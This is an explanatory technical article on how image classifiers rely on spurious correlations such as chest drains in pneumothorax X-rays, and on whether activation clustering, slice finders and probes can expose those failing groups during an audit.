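# How a classifier's activations reveal or hide the spurious correlations it relies on, and what this means for auditing

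## Spurious correlations, hidden activations and the search for failing groups

Ordinary training on labelled images does not restrict a classifier to the part of the image that the label describes. If some other feature usually accompanies the label, the classifier can score well by detecting that feature instead. Researchers call the link between the label and such a feature a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but is not what the task is about. A model that depends on one does well on average but fails on images where the link does not hold. This failure can go unnoticed for a long time because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share the link.

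### The chest-drain case

The standard medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the treatment rather than the disease. This harms patients who have not been treated yet, because their X-rays show no drain and the classifier labels them healthy.

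Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this failure by having a radiologist read through the errors of a publicly available network for ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Collapsed lungs without drains appeared repeatedly among the missed cases. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains, and the team measured the AUC separately for each group. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

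A gap like this does not prove that the model uses the drain, because doctors may drain the largest collapses, which are also the easiest to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* helps address this possibility by grouping cases by the size of the collapse. CheXNet, the classifier whose training recipe the 2019 network had reproduced, did poorly on cases without drains in every size group, and its performance improved notably as the share of cases with drains rose.

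Kina and Petersen (2026) give stronger evidence in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a network on X-rays chosen so that 75% of the images with a collapsed lung, and 25% of the other images, showed a drain. They then tested it separately on images that follow this link and images that break it. The AUC was 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second. An AUC of 0.226 means that the network usually gives a higher score to a patient with a drain and no collapse than to a patient with a collapse and no drain. If the network only found drain-free cases difficult, the AUC would drop towards 0.5. The test data contained only 100 images, though the figures are averages over ten training runs.

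The case has since become a common testbed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites six newer models, all pretrained on images with text, that also do better on X-rays with drains. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the same case to test sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

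Y is the label, here whether the lung has collapsed. C is the correlate, the attribute spuriously linked to the label, here the drain. Crossing Y and C gives four cells, for which Pedersen and colleagues report the following counts in the ChestX-ray14 test set.

| | Drain (C = 1) | No drain (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (Y = 1) | 1,692 (link holds) | 973 (link breaks) |
| No collapsed lung (Y = 0) | 10,494 (link breaks) | 12,437 (link holds) |

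An exception is an image that breaks the link. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute a person could name, and the exceptions together form the correlation slice, where C and Y disagree. A model that relies on drains errs in both cells of this slice. It misses the 973 collapsed lungs without a drain and tends to raise false alarms on the 10,494 images with a drain but no collapsed lung. By these counts, about 14% of the images with a drain show a collapsed lung, against 7% of those without, so a drain is useful evidence of a collapsed lung but not enough to diagnose one.

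These counts are rough. People marked the drains on the collapsed lungs, but a network marked them on all the other images, and Pedersen and colleagues found a drain in three of the five supposedly drain-free images they inspected. They also count drains in only 63% of collapsed lungs, well below the radiologist's 80%. Most hospital datasets don't record drains at all. An auditor then knows which images show a collapsed lung but not which show a drain, and can't simply look up how the model does on each combination of the two.

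### Activations and outside embeddings

An auditor can look for the missing columns inside the model. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the numbers they compute for an image are its activations. Unless stated otherwise, "activations" here means those of the last hidden layer, written Z. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, Z is a list of 512 numbers.

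Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, split a classifier at this point into two functions. The first, g, turns the image into Z, and the second, h, turns Z into a prediction Ŷ. The second function is usually very simple. With two classes it takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes the result into a probability:

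$$P(\hat{Y}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot Z+b)}}$$

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The image affects the prediction only through Z, so two images with identical activations get identical predictions. If adding a drain raises the predicted probability, it must change Z in a way that raises the weighted sum.

An auditor can also represent the same image with an outside embedding, a vector from a different, pretrained model. Two such models, CLIP and BiT, recur in the literature. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch,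 so pictures and phrases share one space. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) instead trained an image network on category labels, using collections of up to 300 million images. Other researchers reuse this network for their own tasks.

An outside embedding may separate objects that the audited classifier never learned to tell apart. But it is the same for every classifier, so it holds no information about what the audited one has learned. The classifier's own activations reflect its training, but they lack whatever information that training discarded.

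### How a slice finder works

A slice finder is an algorithm that searches labelled data for slices on which a model does badly. It needs the trained model and a set of correctly labelled examples, but no list of drains or other attributes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the common two-step design, which represents every example as a vector and then looks for regions of the vector space where errors are dense.

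The case for using activations in the first step rests on an observation by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, that similar inputs tend to have similar activations in the last hidden layer. Their method places a soft-edged ball in the space of activations. Each example i gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre μ,

$$k_i = \max(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0),$$

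and the algorithm adjusts the centre, and the width through τ, until the weighted average of the model's loss is as high as possible. The total weight has to stay above a floor, about 2% of the data for images. Without the floor the ball would shrink onto the single worst mistake. On a network that classified faces by gender, the method brought up faces in profile in one region and young children in another. On chest X-rays the results were more ambiguous.

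George, another method for finding failing groups, was introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022). It compresses the activations and clusters them separately within each class. Domino, also a method for finding failing groups, uses vectors from CLIP or a similar model. It also uses the true label and the model's prediction when clustering, so a slice tends to contain a single type of error, such as only missed cases.

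A method can find a failing group without showing what its members have in common. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that Spotlight and George return examples without explaining why the model fails on them. Several later methods use a separate language model to describe the group, but that model has no connection to the computation that produced the errors, and its description may be wrong.

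A useful slice therefore has to be coherent as well as full of errors. Any random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, as Plumb and colleagues note, but the images may share nothing a person could name. To measure coherence, researchers plant a known slice and check whether the finder returns it. The usual score is precision-at-10, the share of a found slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. If the true slice is collapsed lungs without drains, and seven of the finder's top ten X-rays fit that description, precision-at-10 is 0.7. Ten images drawn at random from the test set in the table would score about 0.04 on average, since 973 of its 25,596 images belong to the slice.

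The score is generous because a finder usually returns several slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues credit it with the best match, which an auditor who does not know the answer cannot pick out. An auditor can also infer little about the other 963 images from ten correct ones. Even so, the best finder in their benchmark missed more than 60% of the planted slices, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*.

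### Why a group fails

A classifier can do poorly on a group for different reasons, and Eyuboglu and colleagues sort slices by cause. In a correlation slice, the model has learned a cue that suggests the wrong label. Besides chest drains, their survey of published failures includes melanoma detectors that depend on the surgical ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles. These detectors do worse on lesions without markings.

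A model fails on a rare slice because it has too few examples to learn from. Mistakes on a small subgroup barely raise the average error during training, so the model may never learn to handle it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture network that caught 98% of fractures overall but 91% of cervical fractures, a less common type.

A noisy-label slice arises when many of the training labels in a subgroup are wrong and the model learns from them. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 on that subgroup and 0.91 overall. Some of the gap is probably due to the disease's signs being subtle.

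*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) deliberately builds all three failures into chest X-ray classifiers. The pneumothorax classifier was trained on data in which support devices were correlated with healthy lungs, the reverse of the natural correlation. The enlarged-heart classifier was trained on very few positive cases in side view. A third classifier, for findings in general, was trained on frontal images with 30% of the positive labels flipped.

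How useful activations are for an audit depends partly on why the model fails. A model that uses drains has to detect them, so its activations should carry information about them. Nothing similar pushes a model to represent a rare type of fracture it has failed to learn. Eyuboglu and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why activations, which perform worse than outside embeddings overall, come much closer to them on correlation slices.

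The categories overlap in practice, because a strong correlation has few exceptions. Two widely used datasets show how few. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way, by minimising average error on the training data, classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

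CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the correlate is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images. Standard training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. In both datasets the smallest group, waterbirds on land or blond men, is about 1% of the training data, so poor accuracy on it can come from the misleading cue, the lack of examples, or both.

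### Four questions about one drain

The claim that a model's activations reveal its dependence on drains can mean several things, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of experiment.

- Do the activations encode the correlate? They do if someone can recover from Z whether the image shows a drain, whether or not the model uses that information. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations.
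- Can a slice finder separate the correlation slice? The collapsed lungs without drains have to lie close together and apart from the cases that the model gets right, and the finder has no drain labels to guide it.
- Can a person name the slice? Someone who looks at the images has to notice that what they share is a missing tube, which is harder to spot than a tube that is there.
- Does the model rely on the correlate? It does if changing the drain alone, with the rest of the image as it was, changes the prediction.

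Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. Eyuboglu and colleagues' survey includes pneumonia networks that could identify very accurately which hospital and department an X-ray came from. This shows that the networks encoded where the X-ray was taken, but further evidence is needed to show that the hospital affected the diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen left their network unchanged and corrected only its output scores, separately for images with and without drains. The AUC rose from 0.226 to 0.73 on cases that break the link between drains and disease, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases that follow it. The network must therefore have already contained information about the lung itself. An auditor who checked only whether the activations encode the disease would have missed that the model ranked many patients in the wrong order.

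Sohoni and colleagues give a good argument that a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation must show in its activations. The prediction is a fixed function of the activations, so if collapsed lungs with and without drains had the same distribution of activations, the model would perform equally well on both. It does not, so the two distributions must differ, and the wider the gap in accuracy, the more they must differ.

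Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue the opposite in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They say that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so the activations may suppress the irregularities that cause failures, and clustering would then not find them. This argument fits scanner noise better than drains, because a drain helps to predict the training label and so training would not teach the network to ignore it.

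The first attempt to find the drain slice by clustering partly succeeded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, a basic clustering algorithm, on the model's activations for the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in the cluster with few, a clear though incomplete separation. On MURA, the same procedure hardly separated the known subgroups. If a model relies on a correlate, its activations should contain a trace of it, but an auditor who searches them can still miss it.

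## What theory guarantees: reliance leaves a trace, but perhaps only in the prediction

If a classifier recognises collapsed lungs better when the X-ray shows a drain, its activations must differ between patients with and without drains, as Sohoni and colleagues argue. Two short derivations give a minimum size for that difference but do not determine its form, so an auditor who does not know about drains may not be able to detect it.

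### From a gap in accuracy to a gap in the activations

Among X-rays that show a collapsed lung (Y = 1), the activations Z follow a distribution P₁ for patients with a drain and P₀ for those without. The network's last step classifies every possible list of activations as "collapsed" or "healthy", and S is the set it classifies as "collapsed". On patients with a drain, the network's accuracy is P₁(S), the probability that Z is in S under P₁. On those without, it is P₀(S).

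Total variation distance compares two distributions on every possible set and keeps the largest difference in probability. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) puts this in terms of yes/no tests: the distance is the largest difference between two groups in how often any single test answers yes. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if some test separates them without error. The set S is one of the sets in the comparison, so the accuracy gap can't exceed the distance:

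$$|P_1(S)-P_0(S)| \;\le\; \sup_A |P_1(A)-P_0(A)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$$

In *Just Train Twice* (2021), a CelebA model with standard training gave the right hair colour for 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, so by this bound the activations of the two groups must be at least 0.42 apart. Accuracy was 96.3% for waterbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land, which gives a minimum distance of 0.24.

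Because the inequality runs in one direction only, a large distance between two groups' activations means that some classifier built on those activations could treat the groups differently, but not that the one under audit does. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured the distance between its activations for low and high digits within each class. The distance was 0.17, about twice that for a random split, although the network was equally accurate on both groups. The groups separate because the network has to represent which digit it sees.

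The distance is also hard to measure, because doing so requires labels for the correlate, which an auditor usually lacks, and estimates are too high for small groups. On a collection of skin images whose smallest group had 60 members, Alloula and colleagues measured a distance above 0.25 for every split they tried, including a random one. The choice of data also matters, because a large network can memorise its training exceptions, as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes. The accuracy gap on the training set then shrinks towards zero, and so does the bound.

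### The same argument in bits

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. I(C;Z|Y) is the information that the activations carry about the drain for someone who already knows the label. To get it, one computes the mutual information separately among collapsed lungs and among healthy lungs, then averages the two results by class size. I(C;Ŷ|Y) is the same quantity with the prediction in place of the activations. Because the network computes Ŷ from Z, the prediction can't contain anything about the drain that the activations lack:

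$$I(C;Z\mid Y) \;=\; I(C;\hat{Y}\mid Y) + I(C;Z\mid \hat{Y},Y) \;\ge\; I(C;\hat{Y}\mid Y)$$

Anyone with the labels and predictions can compute the first term on the right of the equality without looking inside the model. The second term is the information the activations add about the drain once the label and prediction are known. It can't be negative, but the derivation doesn't rule out zero.

### Sorting by right and wrong

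Sohoni and colleagues argue that a group with more errors must lie further across the decision boundary, the surface that divides activations sorted one way from those sorted the other. Their appendix works this out for a class made of two equally large subclasses, on which a model has accuracy x and y:

$$\text{first subclass among correct} = \frac{x}{x+y}, \qquad \text{second subclass among errors} = \frac{1-y}{2-x-y}$$

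Suppose two subclasses have 100 members each, and the model is right on 90% of the first and 60% of the second. It gets 90 + 60 = 150 right, and 60% of these belong to the first subclass. It gets 10 + 40 = 50 wrong, and 80% of these belong to the second. Guessing the subclass at random would be right 50% of the time in both cases. If the accuracies were 100% and 0%, sorting members by whether the model got them right would recover the subclasses perfectly, whatever their sizes.

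The calculation uses only which side of the boundary an example's activations lie on, so it shows how much an auditor can learn from the errors alone. George, the clustering method that the argument supports, partly reflects this because it can cluster examples by, among other quantities, the component of their activations perpendicular to the boundary. That component ranks examples in the same order as the model's score.

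A theorem in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) also locates the separation in the output. It covers a two-layer network in its first training steps. The correlate's contribution to the output grows at each step in proportion to its signal strength and to how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. Outputs for examples that follow the correlation therefore move quickly towards the correct label, while outputs for exceptions move more slowly or in the wrong direction. If the majority is large enough compared with the exceptions and the noise, the two groups become nearly separable by output. The method built on this theorem clusters the network's early outputs.

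### Two thousand patients

Assuming equal group sizes makes the argument look stronger than it is, because exceptions are usually rare. Suppose an audit set contains 2,000 patients with collapsed lungs, 1,900 of whom have drains, and the model is right on 95% of the patients with drains but only 40% of those without.

| | Model correct | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
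| No drain | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 1,845 | 155 | 2,000 |

The accuracy gap is 55 points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.55. But 60 of the 155 errors, or 39%, are patients without a drain, so someone who reads through the errors will mostly see patients with drains. The distance doesn't reflect this because it treats the two groups as equally large. Exceptions form a majority of the errors only if the ratio of the error rates exceeds the ratio of the group sizes. Here the error rate is 12 times as high without a drain (60% against 5%), but patients with drains are 19 times as numerous.

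An auditor could guess each patient's drain status from whether the model classified that patient correctly. Guessing that misclassified patients have no drain and the rest do would be wrong for 135 patients, 95 with drains and 40 without. Guessing that everyone has a drain would be wrong for only 100. Knowing whether the model was right still removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about whether a patient in this class has a drain (0.07 of 0.29 bits).

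The errors are still useful, since the share of drain-free patients among them is nearly eight times the 5% in the whole class. Errors on real data are similarly enriched. *Just Train Twice* describes training a model briefly, collecting its errors on the training set and then training again with extra weight on them. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the errors, compared with 1.2% of the data. On CelebA, the errors included 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the errors.

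Those errors come from both classes, and within one class the exceptions are still a minority. From the paper's figures on how over-represented each group was and the group sizes, we can calculate that waterbirds on water made up about half of all the Waterbirds errors, even though their background matches their class. Waterbirds on land were about 27% of the misclassified waterbirds, and by the same calculation blond men were about 11% of the misclassified blond people. *Just Train Twice* suggests that the ordinary cases appear so often because the waterbird and blond labels are uncommon.

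Wrong labels dilute the errors further. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that a good model will disagree with a wrong label, so mislabelled majority examples can dominate the error set. If annotators had marked 100 more X-rays of healthy lungs as collapsed and the model called all of them healthy, the list would grow to 255 errors, and the untreated patients would make up 24% of it.

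Some methods depend on most errors being exceptions. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for neurons affected by a spurious correlation by comparing each neuron's median activation on the misclassified members of a class with its median on the correctly classified ones. The proof assumes that most errors in the class are exceptions and that the correlate is a far less noisy signal than the genuine feature. Among the 2,000 patients, most of the misclassified and most of the correctly classified have drains, so the difference in medians could easily reflect something else, such as the size of the collapse.

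### A model with two variables

How much the activations add to the list of errors depends on how the network arranges the label and the correlate. A simple model makes the possibilities explicit. Let y be +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one, and let c be +1 for a drain and −1 for none. Then

$$Z = A\,y\,u + B\,c\,v + \text{noise}$$

where u and v are directions in the space of activations, A and B say how strongly the network represents the lung and the drain, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a version in which u and v are separate coordinates. Changing the directions and strengths gives the other arrangements.

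### Label and correlate on separate directions

Suppose u and v are at right angles, with A = 0.73 and B = 3, and the last layer gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.32. This model correctly classifies about 95% of the collapsed lungs with drains and about 40% of those without, as in the table. Within the class, the activations form two clusters whose centres are six standard deviations apart. K-means with two clusters would separate them, misplacing only about three of the 2,000 patients.

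An auditor would then have one cluster with a 5% error rate and another with a 60% error rate. Comparing images from the two gives a fair chance of noticing the drain. But the clusters alone do not show that the model relies on drains. If the last layer gave the drain direction no weight, the same clusters would still form, and the model would be right on about 77% of the images in each.

Li and colleagues prove when this layout exposes exceptions through distance alone. Let ρ be the share of examples that follow the link, and set A to 1. The average collapsed lung then has coordinates 1 for the label and (2ρ−1)B for the drain, because most collapsed lungs come with drains. The average healthy lung has the same coordinates with the signs reversed. A collapsed lung without a drain lies closer to the healthy average if

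$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2 > 1$$

With ρ = 0.95, B only has to exceed 1.05, so the theorem requires a strong correlate, but not a very strong one. It also assumes no noise on the two coordinates that matter.

A clustering algorithm can miss a well-separated cloud if that cloud is small. K-means minimises the total squared distance between examples and the centres of their clusters. If 1% of the collapsed lungs lacked drains instead of 5%, cutting the large cloud in half and grouping the small one with one of the halves would give a lower total than separating the two clouds. Sohoni and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and designed George to look for extra, smaller clusters.

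### Only the correlate encoded

Now suppose A = 0 and B = 3, so the activations encode the drain and nothing about the lung. The model predicts a collapsed lung for nearly everyone with a drain and a healthy lung for nearly everyone else. Clustering the patients with collapsed lungs again gives two clean groups, but the auditor would get the same groups by sorting those patients by whether the model's prediction was right. The errors are the 100 untreated patients and two or three others. The activations add almost nothing because the prediction already shows almost perfectly who has a drain.

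This failure is the easiest to find, because an auditor who suspects the model relies on drains can check whether it tells collapsed lungs from healthy ones among patients who all have drains. The model here can't do that, and replacing its last layer wouldn't help, which makes the failure the hardest to repair. Kina and Petersen's network was different, since it still ranked patients fairly well after they corrected its scores for drains.

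Theory gives some reason to expect networks to come close to this state early in training. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation divided by its strength. If the classes are balanced and exceptions to the correlation are few, then at a certain point early in training the genuine feature contributes at most about √2 times the correlate's ratio divided by the genuine feature's ratio to the output, on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1. If the correlate's ratio is a tenth of the genuine feature's, that is 0.14. The theorem limits only the contribution to the output, so the hidden layer could still encode the genuine feature. In the experiments of *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned the genuine feature later in training and kept the spurious one, so both were encoded.

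### Both on one shared direction

If u and v are the same direction, a drain and a collapse move the activations the same way, so the activations contain only the sum of the two effects. With A = 0.70 and B = 0.95, the activations for collapsed lungs centre on 1.65 with a drain and −0.25 without one. The classifier labels everything above zero "collapsed", so its accuracy on these two groups is again 95% and 40%.

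The centres are now 1.9 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves of equal width must be more than 2 standard deviations apart before their mixture can show two peaks, so the auditor sees a single hump. If k-means is set to return two clusters, it cuts the hump near the middle. The lower-scoring cluster has about 930 patients, and only about a tenth of them lack a drain.

Ranking works much better than clustering in this layout. Of the ten collapsed lungs with the lowest scores, about nine would have no drain, for a precision-at-10 of 0.9. But the auditor could get the same ten from the model's output, without examining its activations. The result also depends on correct labels. Healthy lungs without drains centre on −1.65, so any mislabelled as collapsed would take up the lowest places in the ranking.

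An auditor studying those ten images might well notice that the drain is missing. But the auditor could not confirm from the activations that its absence lowered the scores, because a large collapse without a drain and a faint collapse with one can produce the same number. A probe would detect drains better than chance, but along the same direction as the disease.

This model and the one with separate directions have the same accuracies and the same distribution of scores. In both, the accuracy gap implies a total variation distance of at least 0.55. The actual distance is 0.66 when the directions coincide and above 0.99 when they are separate, and only the model with separate directions has a cluster for the auditor to examine. The guarantee therefore covers only what an auditor could already learn from the predictions. It does not ensure that the drain has its own direction or cluster,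 or that a person could name what the activations contain.

Many theoretical papers assume the convenient layout. In a demonstration by Zheng and colleagues, for instance, the activations consist of three numbers, one each for the genuine feature, the correlate and noise. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks look like this. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests whether the correlate reliably appears as a distinct direction before relying on it. Suppressing selected directions substantially improved accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that the two signals are at least partly separate in those models.

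### No exceptions in the audit data

Suppose finally that every collapsed lung in the audit set has a drain and no healthy lung does. Then c equals y for every patient, and the model reduces to

$$Z = y\,(A\,u + B\,v) + \text{noise}$$

Each class forms one cloud, so clustering within a class returns arbitrary pieces of it, and the model may make no errors. A network that uses only drains (A = 0) and a network that uses only lungs (B = 0) produce the same pattern. Both bounds still hold, but they are uninformative. There is no drain-free group whose accuracy one could compare, and the label fully determines whether there is a drain, so both sides of the information inequality are zero.

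*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains why more data from the same source won't show which rule a classifier follows. Any two classifiers with almost no error on that source must agree on almost every example from it, so a held-out test set from the same source can't distinguish them. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds both score perfectly. The correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell them apart.

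Lee and colleagues' method trains a network with several output layers that fit the same labels but disagree on unlabelled images from elsewhere, then asks a person to label the images on which they disagree most. On data where the label and the correlate coincided completely, the method with four of these labels outperformed two ways of retraining an existing model with 128. An auditor can also look beyond the audit set's labels and predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest methods that highlight the part of an image that influenced a prediction, so that a person can compare it with the part that ought to matter.

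An audit set can lack exceptions by chance. If 1% of collapsed lungs have no drain, a random sample of 100 will include none without a drain about 37% of the time.

A single exception shows which feature is spurious only if its label is trustworthy and the auditor knows what the label is supposed to mean. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a label agrees with one feature 75% of the time and with a second feature 85% of the time, so there are many exceptions to both. The first feature could determine the label, with 25% noise, while the second is spurious, or the second could determine it, with 15% noise, while the first is spurious. The two processes give any particular combination of features and label the same probability, and the paper proves that a similar swap is possible far more generally.

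Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. In the usual version, shape is the genuine feature and colour is the correlate. They also reversed the roles and ran EIIL on both versions. EIIL infers groups from the behaviour of a biased model, then trains a new model to work across them. When the link between the correlate and the label changed at test time, EIIL scored 67.2% on the usual version and 17.8% on the reversed one. In effect, the method depends on the assumption that shape is the genuine feature.

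Extra information can show which feature is spurious. In the example, the spurious feature's link to the label differs between two sources of data while the genuine feature's link does not, so an auditor who knows the source of each data point can tell the features apart. In the chest-drain case, the extra information was the radiologist's knowledge that a drain is a treatment, not a sign of the disease.

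## Clustering and probing the activations of biased classifiers

Experiments on trained networks can show whether a correlate has its own cluster or direction. In a typical study, researchers train a classifier on data with a known correlate, search the classifier's activations without using the correlate's labels, and then score the result against those labels. Most of these searches use clustering. Probing instead uses the correlate's labels in the search itself.

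### How George forms its clusters

George, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, clusters the last-layer activations of a classifier trained in the standard way, separately for each class. It first reduces each image's activations to one or two numbers, either with UMAP, which places images with similar activations close together, or by keeping only the component perpendicular to the decision boundary, which is in effect the model's score. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to these numbers, trying two to ten clusters per class, and keeps the number of clusters with the highest Silhouette score. This score is high when examples lie close to the rest of their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. With UMAP, George also splits each cluster into five to find smaller clusters, and keeps the pieces that improve the score.

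The last step trains a new classifier with the clusters as groups. Training concentrates on whichever cluster has the highest loss, so if a cluster is mostly exceptions, the new classifier should learn to handle them.

### Coloured patches, birds and blond men

The clearest result came from ISIC, a public archive of skin images used to train classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Some patients had a brightly coloured patch stuck to their skin. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports patches in 8,349 of 17,881 benign images and in none of 2,513 malignant ones, so every image with a patch in this set is benign. Sohoni and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 when benign images with patches were excluded.

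George separated the two kinds of benign image almost perfectly. It often split the images without patches across several clusters, but merging those clusters gave a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the cluster contains.

In 70% of runs, George also isolated lesions that had needed a biopsy, a group no one had defined in advance. These lesions appeared in at least 77% of the images in one patch-free cluster and in less than 7% of the images in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC on them was only 0.875.

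The results for rarer groups were much weaker. The table gives the single cluster that best matched each group.

| Failing group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions without a patch | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using BiT embeddings | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

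On Waterbirds and CelebA, the clusters contained most of the exceptions but consisted mainly of other images. By these figures, the CelebA cluster held about 1,220 of the 1,387 blond men and about 7,500 blond women. An auditor would find a man in about one in seven of its pictures, compared with one in 17 among all blond people. The Waterbirds cluster held about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 220 waterbirds on water.

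George clustered the activations differently across these datasets. For the skin images, it used a two-dimensional UMAP map of the activations, in which the patch showed up as a separate region. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it used only the component perpendicular to the decision boundary, taken from a model trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which pushes examples further apart in this direction. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The Waterbirds and CelebA results therefore show that the exceptions were detectable in the prediction, as the theory guarantees, but not that background or gender had its own cluster. On Waterbirds, the UMAP map gave a worse Silhouette score and a less accurate retrained model than the single component did.

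An auditor can still learn from an impure cluster that average accuracy is misleading. On Waterbirds, the original classifier was right on 97.3% of images overall, 76.8% in its worst cluster and 63.3% in the true worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 95.7%, 56.7% and 40.3%. But when George sorts images by the model's score, any model that makes mistakes will have poor accuracy on the lowest-scoring cluster, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the images in a cluster have anything in common.

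### Replacing the activations with BiT embeddings

Sohoni and colleagues also ran George on BiT embeddings instead of the classifier's own activations. On CelebA, the best cluster then contained roughly 1,010 images, 940 of them showing blond men, so an auditor could easily see what most of the images had in common. Among people without blond hair, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

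The retrained classifier's accuracy on the worst group also rose, from 53.7% with clusters of activations to 87.3% with clusters of BiT embeddings. Retraining with the true gender labels gave 89.3%.

The comparison can't show that the hair-colour classifier had lost the information about gender that BiT kept, because it used 2,048 numbers per image from BiT and only one from the classifier. The rest of the classifier's activations might have separated men from women just as well.

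On the other datasets, the classifier's own activations gave better clusters than BiT embeddings. In one of these datasets, the task was to classify whether a handwritten digit was below five, and 95% of the eights were removed from the training data. In 80% of runs, clustering the classifier's activations produced a cluster that was at least 54% eights and contained at least 74% of all the eights. Clustering BiT embeddings never produced a separate cluster of eights. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that task-specific information matters on these datasets, and BiT did not learn from the task's labels.

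An auditor would not have known which representation to choose. BiT embeddings had a lower Silhouette score than the classifier's activations on every dataset, so an auditor following George's automatic rule would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they worked best. A small set of images with group labels would show which representation to use, but an auditor who had one would already know which group to check.

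### What high purity leaves out

Le and colleagues clustered the full activations of a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA. They ran k-means on both classes together and measured purity, the share of images that match the most common value in their cluster. They calculated purity for hair colour, which the network had learned to predict, and for gender, which it had not.

| Number of clusters | Purity for hair colour | Purity for gender |
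|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The clusters matched gender slightly better than they matched the label. Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns the first steps of training, but this network had finished training, so the separation can last beyond those steps.

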